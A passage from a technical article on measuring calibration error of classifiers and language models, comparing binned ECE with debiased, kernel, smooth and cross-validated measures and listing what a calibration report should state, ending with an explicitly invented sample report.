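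The choice of interval mattered more for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data. Its estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues' interval was 0 to 8.3%. They write that their method "suggests the opposite", but the test set was too small to tell whether the model is well calibrated, because the interval includes both 0 and errors as high as 8.3%.

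Hypothesis tests that ignore sampling bias have the same weakness as bootstrap intervals. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected score reject well-calibrated models too often, and recommends the debiased estimator. Comparing the uncorrected score with scores simulated from a perfectly calibrated model, as Roelofs and colleagues do, also avoids these false rejections. This comparison also works for the L1 version, to which Sun and colleagues have not yet extended their interval.

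## Can the choice be built into the measure or avoided?

Debiasing removes noise from each bin's gap, but a researcher still has to choose the bins. Some measures build that choice into the score by penalizing wide bins. Others replace bins with a kernel, a random threshold or a fitted curve. Much of this work starts from a different definition of how miscalibrated a model is.

### How far the predictions would have to move

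Błasiok and colleagues give an exact definition of the *distance to calibration*, the smallest average change to the predictions that would calibrate them:

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-g(X)|$$

Here g ranges over all perfectly calibrated predictors for the same population. The two-point predictor with δ = 0.01 outputs 0.49 when the label is 0 and 0.51 when it is 1, so its true calibration error is 0.49. But a predictor that always outputs 0.5 would be calibrated, and it differs from the two-point predictor by 0.01 on every input, so the distance is about 0.01.

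The distance to calibration never exceeds the true calibration error, because replacing each prediction with the true frequency at that confidence gives a calibrated predictor, and the average change is exactly the true calibration error. A smaller average change may also give a calibrated predictor.

The distance from calibration can be much smaller than the true calibration error. Changing every prediction of Nixon and colleagues' 450/550 classifier to 0.55 would calibrate it, so its distance is about 0.03, while its true calibration error is 0.465. For Rossellini and colleagues' outputs of 0.749 and 0.751, the distance is at most 0.001 and the true calibration error is 0.376. The distance measures how much the predictions would have to change to become calibrated, and even a small change can matter a great deal to someone who acts on a sharp threshold. True calibration error is safer for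 such a user. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* cites a result that this error is an upper bound on what any decision-maker could gain by systematically responding differently to particular predictions.

A further difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.45 for half of all patients and 0.55 for the other half, but the event happens to 55% of the first half and 45% of the second.

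- If all patients within a half have the same risk, the best repair is to output 0.5 for everyone, an average change of 0.05.
- Suppose instead that one in ten patients in the first half is certain to have the event, one in ten in the second half is certain not to, and everyone else has a risk of 50%. Exchanging the outputs of the two small groups calibrates the model. They make up a tenth of all patients and each output moves by 0.10, so the average change is 0.01.

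The predictions and outcomes have the same distribution in both situations, so any measure computed from them alone must have the same value in both, even though the distance is 0.01 in one and 0.05 in the other. Błasiok and colleagues use *lower distance* and *upper distance* for the smallest and largest distances compatible with the predictions and outcomes, and prove that the upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower.

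They call a measure *consistent* if it is bounded above and below by powers of the distance. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) warn in *Smooth ECE* that this is unrelated to statistical consistency, which concerns what happens as the sample grows.

### Adding the width of the bins

Binned ECE can be far below the distance to calibration. With fifteen equal-width bins the two-point predictor scores zero, and with ten the 450/550 classifier scores 0.003, a tenth of its distance. Błasiok and colleagues prove that adding the average bin width repairs this for any set of bins. With unlimited data,

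$$\text{dCE}(f)\ \le\ \text{binned ECE}+\sum_b P_b\,w_b$$

where P_b is bin b's share of the predictions and w_b is its width. For equal-width bins the sum is just w.

The proof replaces every prediction in a bin with the true frequency in that bin, which makes the model calibrated. Each prediction moves first to the bin's mean confidence and then to the bin's true frequency. The first step is at most the bin's width, and the second is the bin's gap. Averaged over all predictions, the first step is at most the average bin width and the second equals binned ECE, so the total movement is at most their sum. When errors cancel inside a wide bin, the gap understates the calibration error, and the width term compensates.

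The table applies this to the two-point predictor, whose distance is about 0.01.

| Equal-width bins | Do 0.49 and 0.51 share a bin? | Binned ECE | Width | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 0.49 | 0.100 | 0.59 |
| 15 | Yes | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 49 | Yes | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50 | No | 0.49 | 0.020 | 0.51 |

All four sums are valid upper limits on the distance, but two are too high to be useful. Adding one bin raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.51.

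Every set of bins gives a valid limit, so we can look for the lowest. Błasiok and colleagues define the *interval calibration error* as the smallest value of binned ECE plus average bin width over all ways of dividing the scale. For the two-point predictor, the best division puts both outputs in a single interval from 0.49 to 0.51, which gives 0.02. The intervals on either side add nothing because they hold no predictions. For the 450/550 classifier, an interval from 0.52 to 0.58 gives 0.063.

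The interval calibration error is always at least the upper distance and at most four times the square root of the lower distance. No measure based only on predictions and outcomes can track the distance more closely than a square-root relation like this one. The relation is still loose, since a lower distance of 0.01 allows an interval calibration error as high as 0.4.

### Shifting the edges at random

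Searching through every possible set of intervals is impractical. Błasiok and colleagues instead propose using bins of equal width w, shifting all the edges together by a random amount between 0 and w, and averaging the binned ECE over many shifts.

For the two-point predictor and a width of 0.1, an edge falls between 0.49 and 0.51 in 20% of shifts, so the average is 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098, compared with 0.49 for ten fixed bins. With a width of 1/15, an edge separates the outputs in 30% of shifts, so the average is 0.147, compared with zero for fifteen fixed bins. Averaging over shifts means the result no longer depends on where the edges lie. It also removes the jumps, so the average shrinks in proportion to the gap as the two outputs move closer together. The width still affects the average, but gradually.

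To remove the remaining choice, their procedure tries widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, adds each width to its shifted average, and keeps the lowest sum. For the two-point predictor, the lowest sum is 0.203, at a width of 1/8. This is about twenty times the distance, so even a measure with a guarantee can be very loose.

For people who want to keep ordinary bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the edges at random and adding the average bin width to the score. The drawback is that the added width can be much larger than the binned ECE. With ten equal-width bins, it adds 0.1, so two networks with binned ECEs of 0.02 and 0.04 would score 0.12 and 0.14. Their order stays the same, but most of each score now comes from the bin width.

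Narrower bins do not rescue the idea on test sets of ordinary size, because they bring back sampling bias. Consider a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its noise floor is about 0.31√(B/n), so the average sum is about

$$\frac{1}{B}+0.31\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

With 1,000 cases, the lowest value the sum can take is 0.087, at about 34 bins. With 10,000 cases, it is 0.04, at about 74 bins. The sum can rule out terrible calibration but cannot show that one good model is better calibrated than another.

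Błasiok and colleagues tested several measures on simulated data, with 10,000 cases and again with 1,000. They started with perfectly calibrated predictions spread evenly over the scale, then made the model overconfident or underconfident by rescaling the predictions without changing the outcomes. For overconfident models, all the measures rose and fell together.

Binned ECE and the consistent measures diverged for underconfident models. Extreme underconfidence pushes every prediction towards 0.5, and since half the outcomes are positive, a model that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated. The distance to calibration and the consistent measures therefore fall to zero. Binned ECE instead settles near 0.25, because the experiment used 20 equal-width bins, which have an edge at exactly 0.5. However close the predictions come to 0.5, the event happens in 75% of cases just above that edge and 25% of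 cases just below it.

### A limit on how fast the weights may change

True calibration error also equals the largest possible average of w(f(X))(Y − f(X)), where the weight w(p) for each confidence p lies between −1 and 1. The best weights are +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident.

*Smooth calibration error*, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008 under another name, adds the restriction that the weights at any two confidences may differ by no more than the confidences themselves do. The weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02 instead of 2, which reduces the two-point predictor's score from 0.49 to 0.0049. Błasiok and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error lies between half and twice the lower distance, and show how to compute it by linear programming.

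A researcher has nothing to adjust here, but the slope limit of 1 is still a choice. With a limit of 10 the same predictor would score 0.049, and with a limit of 100 it would score 0.49, its true calibration error. Like bin width, the slope limit determines how far apart two confidences must be before opposite errors count separately. But everybody uses the same slope limit, so two published scores at least refer to the same quantity, which is an advantage over bins.

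Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list four properties one might want in a measure of calibration error: it should support simple decision-making, be efficient to estimate, change little when the predictions change slightly, and extend to many classes. True calibration error has only the first property and smooth calibration error has the first three, but no known measure has all four.

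### Comparing pairs of predictions

The *Laplace-kernel calibration error* looks at every pair of cases:

$$\text{kCE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i-p_i)(y_j-p_j)\,e^{-|p_i-p_j|}}$$

A pair of predictions raises the score if their errors are in the same direction and lowers it if they are in opposite directions. The last factor reduces a pair's influence as the predictions move apart. It is 1 when the predictions are equal and 0.37 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

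The two-point predictor scores 0.049. The scale inside the exponential still has to be chosen, and it changes the score. Dividing |p_i − p_j| by 0.1 would make the factor fall ten times as fast and raise the score to 0.148. The shape of the kernel matters too. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel gives a consistent measure but the more familiar Gaussian kernel, e^(−(p_i − p_j)²), does not. They construct populations whose error under the Gaussian kernel is exponentially small although their smooth calibration error is not.

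The formula is closely related to binning. Suppose we draw a bin width at random from a gamma distribution with mean 2, shift the bin edges at random, add up the errors in each bin, and sum the squares of these totals. Błasiok and colleagues use an older technique by Rahimi and Recht to show that the average result over the random draws, divided by n², is exactly the squared kernel error. The bin width is greater than the entire probability scale in 74% of draws and below 0.1 in fewer than one draw in 200. The Laplace kernel therefore averages over mostly coarse bins, which explains why errors of opposite sign at 0.49 and 0.51 cancel almost completely.

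Coarse bins also produce little noise. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences around 0.9 and 1,000 test cases, the average kernel error is at most 0.0095, compared with 0.029 for binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. The noise comes from pairing each case with itself, as in the L2 version of binned ECE.

The full sum has n² terms, but a random sample of about 10n pairs is usually enough.

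### SmoothECE and its automatic bandwidth

Błasiok and Nakkiran wanted a consistent measure that one could also read off a reliability diagram. They suspect that binned ECE has stayed popular partly because one can see it in the diagram. Their *SmoothECE* replaces bins with a Gaussian kernel K_σ of bandwidth σ:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right|dt$$

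At each point t on the scale, the sum weights the errors of nearby predictions, with the nearest counting most. The absolute value comes after the smoothing, so errors of opposite sign within about σ of each other cancel, as they would in a bin. The kernel reflects at 0 and 1 so that none of its weight falls outside that range.

Increasing the bandwidth σ never raises the score, so the score equals σ at exactly one bandwidth. Błasiok and Nakkiran define SmoothECE as that value. The reason for this rule is that the score plus σ is an upper bound on the distance to calibration, just as binned ECE plus bin width is, and the rule makes the two terms equal. SmoothECE is at least half the distance to calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance.

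The next table shows what this means for the two-point predictor with δ = 0.01.

| Bandwidth σ | smECE at that bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.078 |
| 0.062 (automatic) | 0.062 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 |

SmoothECE smooths the errors y − p, which corresponds to comparing the observed frequency in a window with the mean confidence there rather than with the window's centre. If it smoothed the outcomes and compared them with the centre t, a perfectly calibrated model that always outputs 0.5 would get a score of about 0.8σ. Błasiok and Nakkiran smooth the outcomes when they draw the diagram, because otherwise the curve could go below 0 or above 1. They prove that at the automatic bandwidth, the error visible in the diagram is within a constant factor of the score.

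SmoothECE still has sampling bias. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, setting the noise equal to the bandwidth gives a SmoothECE of roughly 0.030 with 1,000 cases and 0.014 with 10,000. Binned ECE gives the same values with about 9 and 20 equal-width bins, respectively. So for a well-calibrated model, the automatic bandwidth behaves like a number of bins that grows in proportion to n^(1/3), the same growth rate that follows from Futami and Fujisawa's bound.

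Some researchers fix the bandwidth σ instead of using the automatic rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which studies language models, sets σ = 0.05 so that the scores resemble binned ECE with bins 0.05 wide and are easier to compare with earlier work. The guarantees are weaker with this fixed σ: the score lies between the distance minus 0.05 and 21 times the distance. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) draws its smoothed diagram with σ = 0.1 and finds that it mostly agrees with the binned one. Both choices are sensible, but on the two-point predictor the score at σ = 0.05 is twice the score at σ = 0.1, so the name "SmoothECE", like "ECE", does not fully specify the measure.

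*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns against confusing SmoothECE with another kernel measure of the same name or with smooth calibration error. It also describes two older kernel measures, which use widths of 0.08 and 0.01. The developers of each tuned the width on data, and those who chose 0.08 found that their results were not sensitive to the width.

Błasiok and Nakkiran demonstrate the method on an image classifier, solar flare forecasts, Finnish rain forecasts and a simulated dataset. These examples compare diagrams and do not measure how accurate the scores are. The Finnish forecasters announced only multiples of 10%, and Błasiok and Nakkiran accept one bin per announced value as a reasonable alternative for their forecasts.

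*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that SmoothECE plots revealed the problems with one recalibration method but made it hard to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression. The comparison was hard because the plots do not show how well the recalibrated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, and a better choice of bandwidth would not change that.

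### Choosing a bandwidth for the frequency curve

Another group of kernel methods estimates true calibration error itself. They estimate the true frequency at each prediction with a weighted average of the other cases' outcomes, then average the gap between that estimate and the prediction. The result depends heavily on the bandwidth, h.

A common way to set h is by maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that best describes how the predictions are distributed. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, argue that this is the wrong criterion for estimating calibration error. As the sample grows, maximum likelihood favours extremely small bandwidths, and the estimated frequency at a prediction becomes little more than the outcome of its nearest neighbour. As with one case per bin, the variance of the estimated frequency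 then adds a positive bias to the squared calibration error.

Their alternative, *Risk Alignment*, uses the fact that the Brier score splits into calibration error and a remainder. For each case, the method adds the estimated calibration error (R̂ − f)² to the estimated remainder R̂(1 − R̂), where R̂ is the estimated frequency at prediction f. It then compares the sum with the actual squared error (y − f)² and picks the bandwidth that makes the two match most closely. The variance of R̂ increases the first term and decreases the second by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum.

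A little algebra shows what the method does for yes-or-no events. The difference between the two sides is

$$(\hat R-f)^2+\hat R(1-\hat R)-(y-f)^2=(1-2f)(\hat R-y)$$

If the method squares these differences, Risk Alignment is ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation of the frequency curve, except that predictions near 0.5 have almost no influence. That should do little harm for a confident image classifier, but it is a greater concern for a model whose predictions cluster near 0.5.

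The best bandwidth depends on what the measure is for. Zhou and colleagues report that Risk Alignment chose larger bandwidths than likelihood did and gave better calibration estimates across several network designs and datasets. Błasiok and Nakkiran say that minimizing regression error is not enough to choose the bandwidth for SmoothECE, because they want it to track the distance to calibration.

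### Two bins with a random threshold

Two bins sound far too coarse for measuring calibration. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* nevertheless builds a measure with a guarantee out of them, by moving the boundary. Choose a threshold q at random between 0 and 1, put the predictions below q in one bin and the rest in the other, and compute

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\Big(\sum_{p_i<q}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{p_i\ge q}(p_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right]$$

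The *averaged two-bin calibration error* is the average of this over all thresholds. Replacing the squares with absolute values and n² with n gives an L1 version, which is always between one third and three times the lower distance. For the two-point predictor, 2% of thresholds separate the two outputs, and each of these gives a value of 0.49. The errors cancel at all other thresholds, so the L1 version is 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098.

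Smooth calibration error is the easiest way to see why this works with only two bins. A weight that rises gradually from −1 to 1 is an average of weights that each jump from −1 to 1 at a single threshold. Averaging over thresholds therefore covers every gradual weighting at once.

The squared version is also *truthful*, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Binned ECE lacks this property, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose every case has a slightly different true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. If each bin holds only identical predictions, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities scores at least 1/3, but one who ignores the evidence and always predicts 0.5 scores close to zero on a large sample.

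The paper proves truthfulness by calculating the noise. If the outcomes are independent and case i has true probability q_i, then

$$\text{expected score}=\text{score against the true probabilities}+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

The last term does not depend on the predictions, so two models that predict the same events on the same test set have the same sampling bias, which favours neither of them on average. Ordinary binned ECE does not guarantee this. The guarantee also does not fully hold for top-label calibration, where the event is that the model's *own* answer is right, because a more accurate model has a smaller noise term.

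These results come from proofs, not from tests on real classifiers. They also assume that outcomes are independent, so they don't apply when, for example, neighbouring pixels of one image are treated as separate cases.

The built-in choice is to spread the thresholds evenly, which gives the difference between 0.990 and 0.999 the same weight as the difference between 0.500 and 0.509. A random threshold separates either pair 0.9% of the time. If nearly all of a network's confidences were above 0.99, opposite errors within that range would hardly affect the score. Distance to calibration has the same property because it measures changes on the ordinary probability scale. Błasiok and Nakkiran extend SmoothECE to other scales, including log-odds, on which 0.990 and 0.999 are about 64 times as far apart as 0.500 and 0.509.

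The table compares the L1 two-bin version with the other measures on two examples, with unlimited data.

| Measure | Built-in choice | Two-point predictor, δ = 0.01 | 450/550 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | None | 0.49 | 0.465 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | Width and edges | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Binned ECE, 15 bins | Width and edges | 0 | 0.465 |
| Distance to calibration | Probability scale | 0.01 | 0.03 |
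| Interval calibration error | Charge per unit of width | 0.02 | 0.063 |
| Smooth calibration error | Slope limit of 1 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Laplace-kernel error | Kernel scale of 1 | 0.049 | 0.079 |
| SmoothECE | Bandwidth equal to the score | 0.062 | 0.105 |
| Two-bin error, L1 version | Even spread of thresholds | 0.010 | 0.031 |

The last five measures all come with guarantees, and the two-point predictor is the better calibrated one by all five, but the worse one by true calibration error. The five measures also give values that differ by a factor of twelve for the same predictor, so a SmoothECE of 0.06 in one paper and a smooth calibration error of 0.005 in another could describe identical predictions.

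### Scoring a fitted correction on new data

V-ECE, the 2026 estimator by Berta and colleagues, keeps true calibration error as its target. It asks how much a recalibration method could improve the predictions:

1. Split the test data into several parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function ĝ on all parts but one.
3. On the part left out, multiply each error y − f by +1 if ĝ would raise that prediction and by −1 if it would lower it, and take the average.
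4. Repeat for every part and average the results.

If ĝ gets every direction right, V-ECE equals the true calibration error on average, and wrong directions can only lower that average. V-ECE is therefore, on average, a lower bound on the true error for any recalibration function. Because the signs come from other cases, a perfectly calibrated classifier scores zero on average. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator of the true error is unbiased, even in the simplest setting.

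Unlike binned ECE, V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and always overconfident by 0.01, and the test set has 1,000 cases. Binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins averages 0.030. Suppose V-ECE uses five parts and a recalibration function that can only move all confidences up or down together. The function moves them in the right direction about 83% of the time, so V-ECE averages 0.0065. Neither average equals the true error of 0.01, but V-ECE's is much closer. A single V-ECE result can be negative.

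The remaining choice is the recalibration method. In the construction by Kumar and colleagues, the true frequency alternates between 1 and 0 as confidence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Temperature scaling moves all predictions below 0.5 in one direction and all above it in the other, so V-ECE based on temperature scaling alone would be zero for this model. Berta and colleagues therefore start with temperature scaling and add gradient boosting, which builds a more flexible correction from many small steps. With enough data, this can capture more complicated patterns, but no method can capture all of them.

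V-ECE was tested on semi-synthetic tasks built from real classifiers, where the true error is known. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for binary problems and the most accurate of five for problems with many classes. This is better evidence than most new measures have, because the estimates were checked against a known answer. But the result depends on the benchmark's calibration curves resembling those of the classifiers people want to measure.

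V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. A single total hides that distinction, although the two call for opposite corrections.

### When ordinary ECE is good enough

Much of the case against ECE rests on its discontinuity: an arbitrarily small change to the predictions can change the true calibration error by almost 0.5. Chidambaram and colleagues worked out exactly where such jumps can occur. If other networks behave like the ones they tested, on which binned ECE stayed close to their noise-smoothed measure, the discontinuity is a real flaw that seldom matters in practice. (The amount of noise in that measure is, once again, a bandwidth.)

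The measures should agree when a network is overconfident at every confidence level. Its true calibration error is then its average confidence minus the event's overall frequency. Any calibrated predictor has an average prediction equal to that frequency, so making the network calibrated must lower its average confidence by at least this difference. The distance to calibration therefore equals the true calibration error. With unlimited data, binned ECE, smooth calibration error, SmoothECE and the L1 two-bin error also equal the true calibration error.

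For example, if the true frequency at confidence c is c² and the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all of these measures except the Laplace-kernel error give 1/6, or 0.167. The Laplace-kernel error is lower because it gives less weight to pairs of predictions whose confidences are far apart. Someone measuring a clearly overconfident network on a large test set can use ordinary binned ECE without worrying much about the alternatives.

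The measures give different values when a model is overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others, which is typical after recalibration. Binned ECE then depends on its bins, SmoothECE may be well below the true calibration error, and V-ECE depends on whether its recalibration method can detect the miscalibration that the previous method left. The relplot package on PyPI makes it easy to compute SmoothECE, which the package's developers recommend, along with Laplace-kernel error and binned ECE. If these three differ for a recalibrated model, the likely causes are errors of opposite sign at nearby confidences and sampling noise. Repeating the calculation on half the data helps distinguish the two causes, because only the noise should grow.

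## What should a report of calibration error state?

Researchers who use binned ECE still group predictions differently. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 equal-width bins to test models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* uses 10 equal-width bins for Laya, one of the same models. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* uses 11 equal-mass bins, following Sturges' rule. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses the sweep method for 30 language models. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) defines ECE with m equal-width bins but does not give a value for m in the definition.

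Software defaults differ too. TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error* documentation gives defaults of 15 equal-width bins and the L1 norm. The examples in calzone's *Exepected Calibration Error(ECE) and Maximum Calibration Error (MCE)* use 10 bins, either equal-width or equal-count. scikit-learn's *calibration_curve* defaults to five equal-width bins and returns the points of a reliability diagram rather than a score.

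On calzone's simulated, well-calibrated data, the ten-bin ECE for top answers is 0.0096 with equal-width bins and 0.0095 with equal-mass bins. For the probability of class 1, it is 0.0121 with equal-width bins and 0.0087 with equal-mass bins. All four values come from the same predictions, and "ECE with ten bins" could describe any of them.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* counts 82 major metrics, many with their own settings. Readers therefore cannot tell from "ECE" alone what someone computed.

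### How Humanity's Last Exam groups its predictions

Some widely quoted calibration figures for language models come from a test of 2,500 expert-level questions introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each model gives a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer, and the published score is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, the L2 version. The paper's evaluation section cites earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues as the source of the code but does not describe the bins. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, mentions only "the default hyperparameters".

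A reader has to look at code to find the bin size. The pytorch-ood library's port of Hendrycks's function defaults to the L2 norm and equal-mass bins of 100 cases (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*). *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, also used bins of 100 predictions. At 100 per bin, 2,500 questions would make 25 bins.

At that size, chance would give a perfectly calibrated model an RMS error of about 5 percentage points at most, so noise is not a serious problem. On the leaderboard, the most accurate model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next most accurate answers 46.5% correctly and has an error of 20 points.

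However, the loop in the ported function wrongly skips the last bin, which holds the most confident answers, so that bin contributes no error. With 100 to 199 test cases there is only one bin, so the function returns zero for any classifier.

Judging by published figures, the same thing may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam. An RMS error that covers every answer cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Scale AI reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 had an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%, a difference of 85 points, but a calibration error of only 83. Leaving out one of 25 equally bad bins would multiply the error by √(24/25), reducing it from 85 to about 83. Unanswered questions may instead have counted as wrong in the accuracy but been left out of the calibration error.

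Other benchmarks change the bin size. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proofs in theoretical computer science, follows Humanity's Last Exam but puts 40 cases in each bin for its 398 problems. *AssertBench* (2025) uses 50. With these bin sizes, the noise floor for RMS error can reach 8 points for *TCSAlgBench* and 7 for *AssertBench*. If the code for *TCSAlgBench* also skips the last bin, it leaves out the 78 most confident answers, a fifth of the test.

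### What to state

Each item in this list can change the score while the model stays the same.

- **Which predictions the score covers.** Say whether it uses the top answer, one class or all classes, and where the probability comes from. Laya returns two numbers that a user might take for its confidence. On the same 1,040 items, ECE is 0.072 for the probability of the chosen answer and 0.307 for a field based on how concentrated the probabilities are. Documentation can mislead here. TorchMetrics describes its yes-or-no version as "top-label", but the maximum error in its worked example, 0.317, comes from scoring the probability of class 1. Scoring the top answers would give 0.29.
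- **Sample size.** Give the number of independent cases as well as the number of predictions. Amit and colleagues score more than 50,000 small units, such as single entries in a matrix. They found that earlier mistakes in an answer make later ones more likely, so these units carry less information than 50,000 separate questions.
- **The number and type of bins, or the tolerance.** For a window, give its half-width, the allowed gap, and whether the frequency is compared with the centre or the mean confidence. For a kernel method, give the bandwidth or the rule that chose it.
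- **Edge and tie rules.** Amit and colleagues and the Laya tutorial both put a value on an edge into the lower bin. The tutorial's code also puts a confidence of exactly 0 into the first bin, whereas the other definition leaves it out. Tie rules matter most for stated confidences, which pile up on a few round numbers.
- **The norm.** TorchMetrics scores five predictions with two bins and gets 0.290 for L1, 0.292 for L2 and 0.317 for the maximum. The differences are often larger.
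- **Weighting.** Say whether bins count in proportion to their cases or equally. "ACE" is ambiguous, and one package manual on R-universe uses it for the plain average over non-empty bins. If the test contains several groups, also say whether the score pools them. Laya's ECE is 0.073 when all items are pooled and 0.143 when it is the average of the scores for four groups, because one large group is underconfident and another is overconfident.
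- **Cut-offs and missing values.** Scale AI's calibration plot for Humanity's Last Exam leaves out bins with fewer than 30 responses. The code in *AssertBench* drops cases that have no confidence. If a model tends to omit its confidence on hard questions, dropping those cases changes what the score measures.
- **Software and version.** The skipped bin in the ported function is one reason. Changes to the edge rule between versions of a library are another.
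- **Whether the choice came before the results.** Someone who tries several bin counts can pick the one that makes a model look best, or a recalibration method look most effective.
- **Whether the same bins or data played a part in fitting.** Histogram binning and isotonic regression score zero on the items used to fit them. Amit and colleagues compare several recalibration methods and apply the best one before they score calibration, so a reader of such results needs to know which data each step used.

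### What to show

Even with all these details, a reader cannot tell from a single score how much of it is noise or how much error the bins hide. Five additions help the reader judge both.

A report should first give the calibration error for a range of bin counts. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) varies the number of bins in its diagrams because no setting is perfect. Doubling the number of equal-width bins is especially useful because it splits each bin in two, which cannot increase the cancellation between overconfidence and underconfidence within bins.

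The second is the score that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. Anyone with the raw predictions can simulate it:

1. Keep the model's confidences and discard the real outcomes.
2. For each case, draw a new outcome at random, "correct" with a probability equal to the confidence. A case with a confidence of 0.8 is correct in 80% of draws.
3. Compute ECE on the invented outcomes with exactly the same code and bins.
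4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Report the average and the 95th percentile of these scores.

The invented outcomes match the confidences by construction, so any error in step 3 is due to chance. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) uses the same model of perfect calibration, in which each outcome is drawn independently at the stated probability. Sharma and colleagues use 200 repetitions and call the average the "null ECE". The Laya tutorial uses 300 and reports the 95th percentile.

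| Group of Laya questions | Cases | ECE | 95th percentile for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 11 or more options | 270 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Ratings on a scale | 89 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The yes-or-no group has nearly three times the ECE of the largest group, but only the largest group's ECE is above its baseline. The group with 11 or more options is not the largest, but it has the lowest baseline because most of its confidences are close to 1, where simulated outcomes hardly vary.

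Sharma and colleagues divide each ECE by its baseline average and note that chance alone can produce ratios up to about 1.5. The ratio is a quick guide, but that limit depends on the bins. The ratio is also undefined for a model that always assigns 100% confidence, because its simulated outcomes are always correct and the baseline is zero. The baseline's 95th percentile is safer to report than the ratio.

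The third addition is a debiased error with a confidence interval. The debiased error estimates how large the miscalibration is, whereas the baseline helps show whether there is any. R-universe's *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities* (2026) describes an R package, probcal, with debiased errors and bootstrap intervals. Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the true error is near zero, so the interval by Sun and colleagues is the better choice in that case.

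The report should also include a reliability diagram with the number of cases in each bin. The diagram shows where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, which ECE does not show. *A comprehensive review* recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than at its centre, because the centre can mislead when predictions are unevenly spread. Its example diagram also has error bars.

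The last is a *proper score*, which a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is the simplest one and needs no bins. As *AugMix* explains, it equals the squared L2 calibration error plus a remainder:

$$\text{Brier}=(\text{L2 calibration error})^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here p is the true frequency at each confidence. The remainder is low when the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

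A Brier score is easier to interpret alongside a simple baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models with someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence, for an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of its fifteen models did worse. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it becomes infinite when a model assigns zero probability to the actual outcome. Sharma and colleagues therefore raise any probability below 0.0001 to that value. A report that uses such a floor should state it.

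A report should state accuracy alongside all of these. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that always answers incorrectly and gives each answer a confidence of 0%. Its calibration error and the Brier score of its stated confidences are both zero.

### A sample report for 1,000 cases

All the data in this example are invented.

> The test set holds 1,000 independent questions with four options each. Only the model's top answer is scored, and confidence is the probability the model computes for that answer. The model answered 692 questions correctly (69.2%), with an average confidence of 77.2%. No cases are missing and there is no cut-off. The main measure is L1 binned ECE with ten equal-mass bins, weighted by the number of cases. These choices were fixed in the analysis plan before the model ran. Ties stay in one bin, and a value on an edge goes into the lower bin.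 The model was not recalibrated. The code is version 1.2 of the project's public script. ECE is 0.080. In 1,000 simulations, a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences had an average ECE of 0.028, with a 95th percentile of 0.041. The debiased L2 error is 0.078 (90% interval 0.045 to 0.101, Sun and colleagues' method, same bins). The Brier score is 0.190, compared with 0.213 for always stating 69.2% confidence.

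The report would continue with a reliability diagram drawn from these figures:

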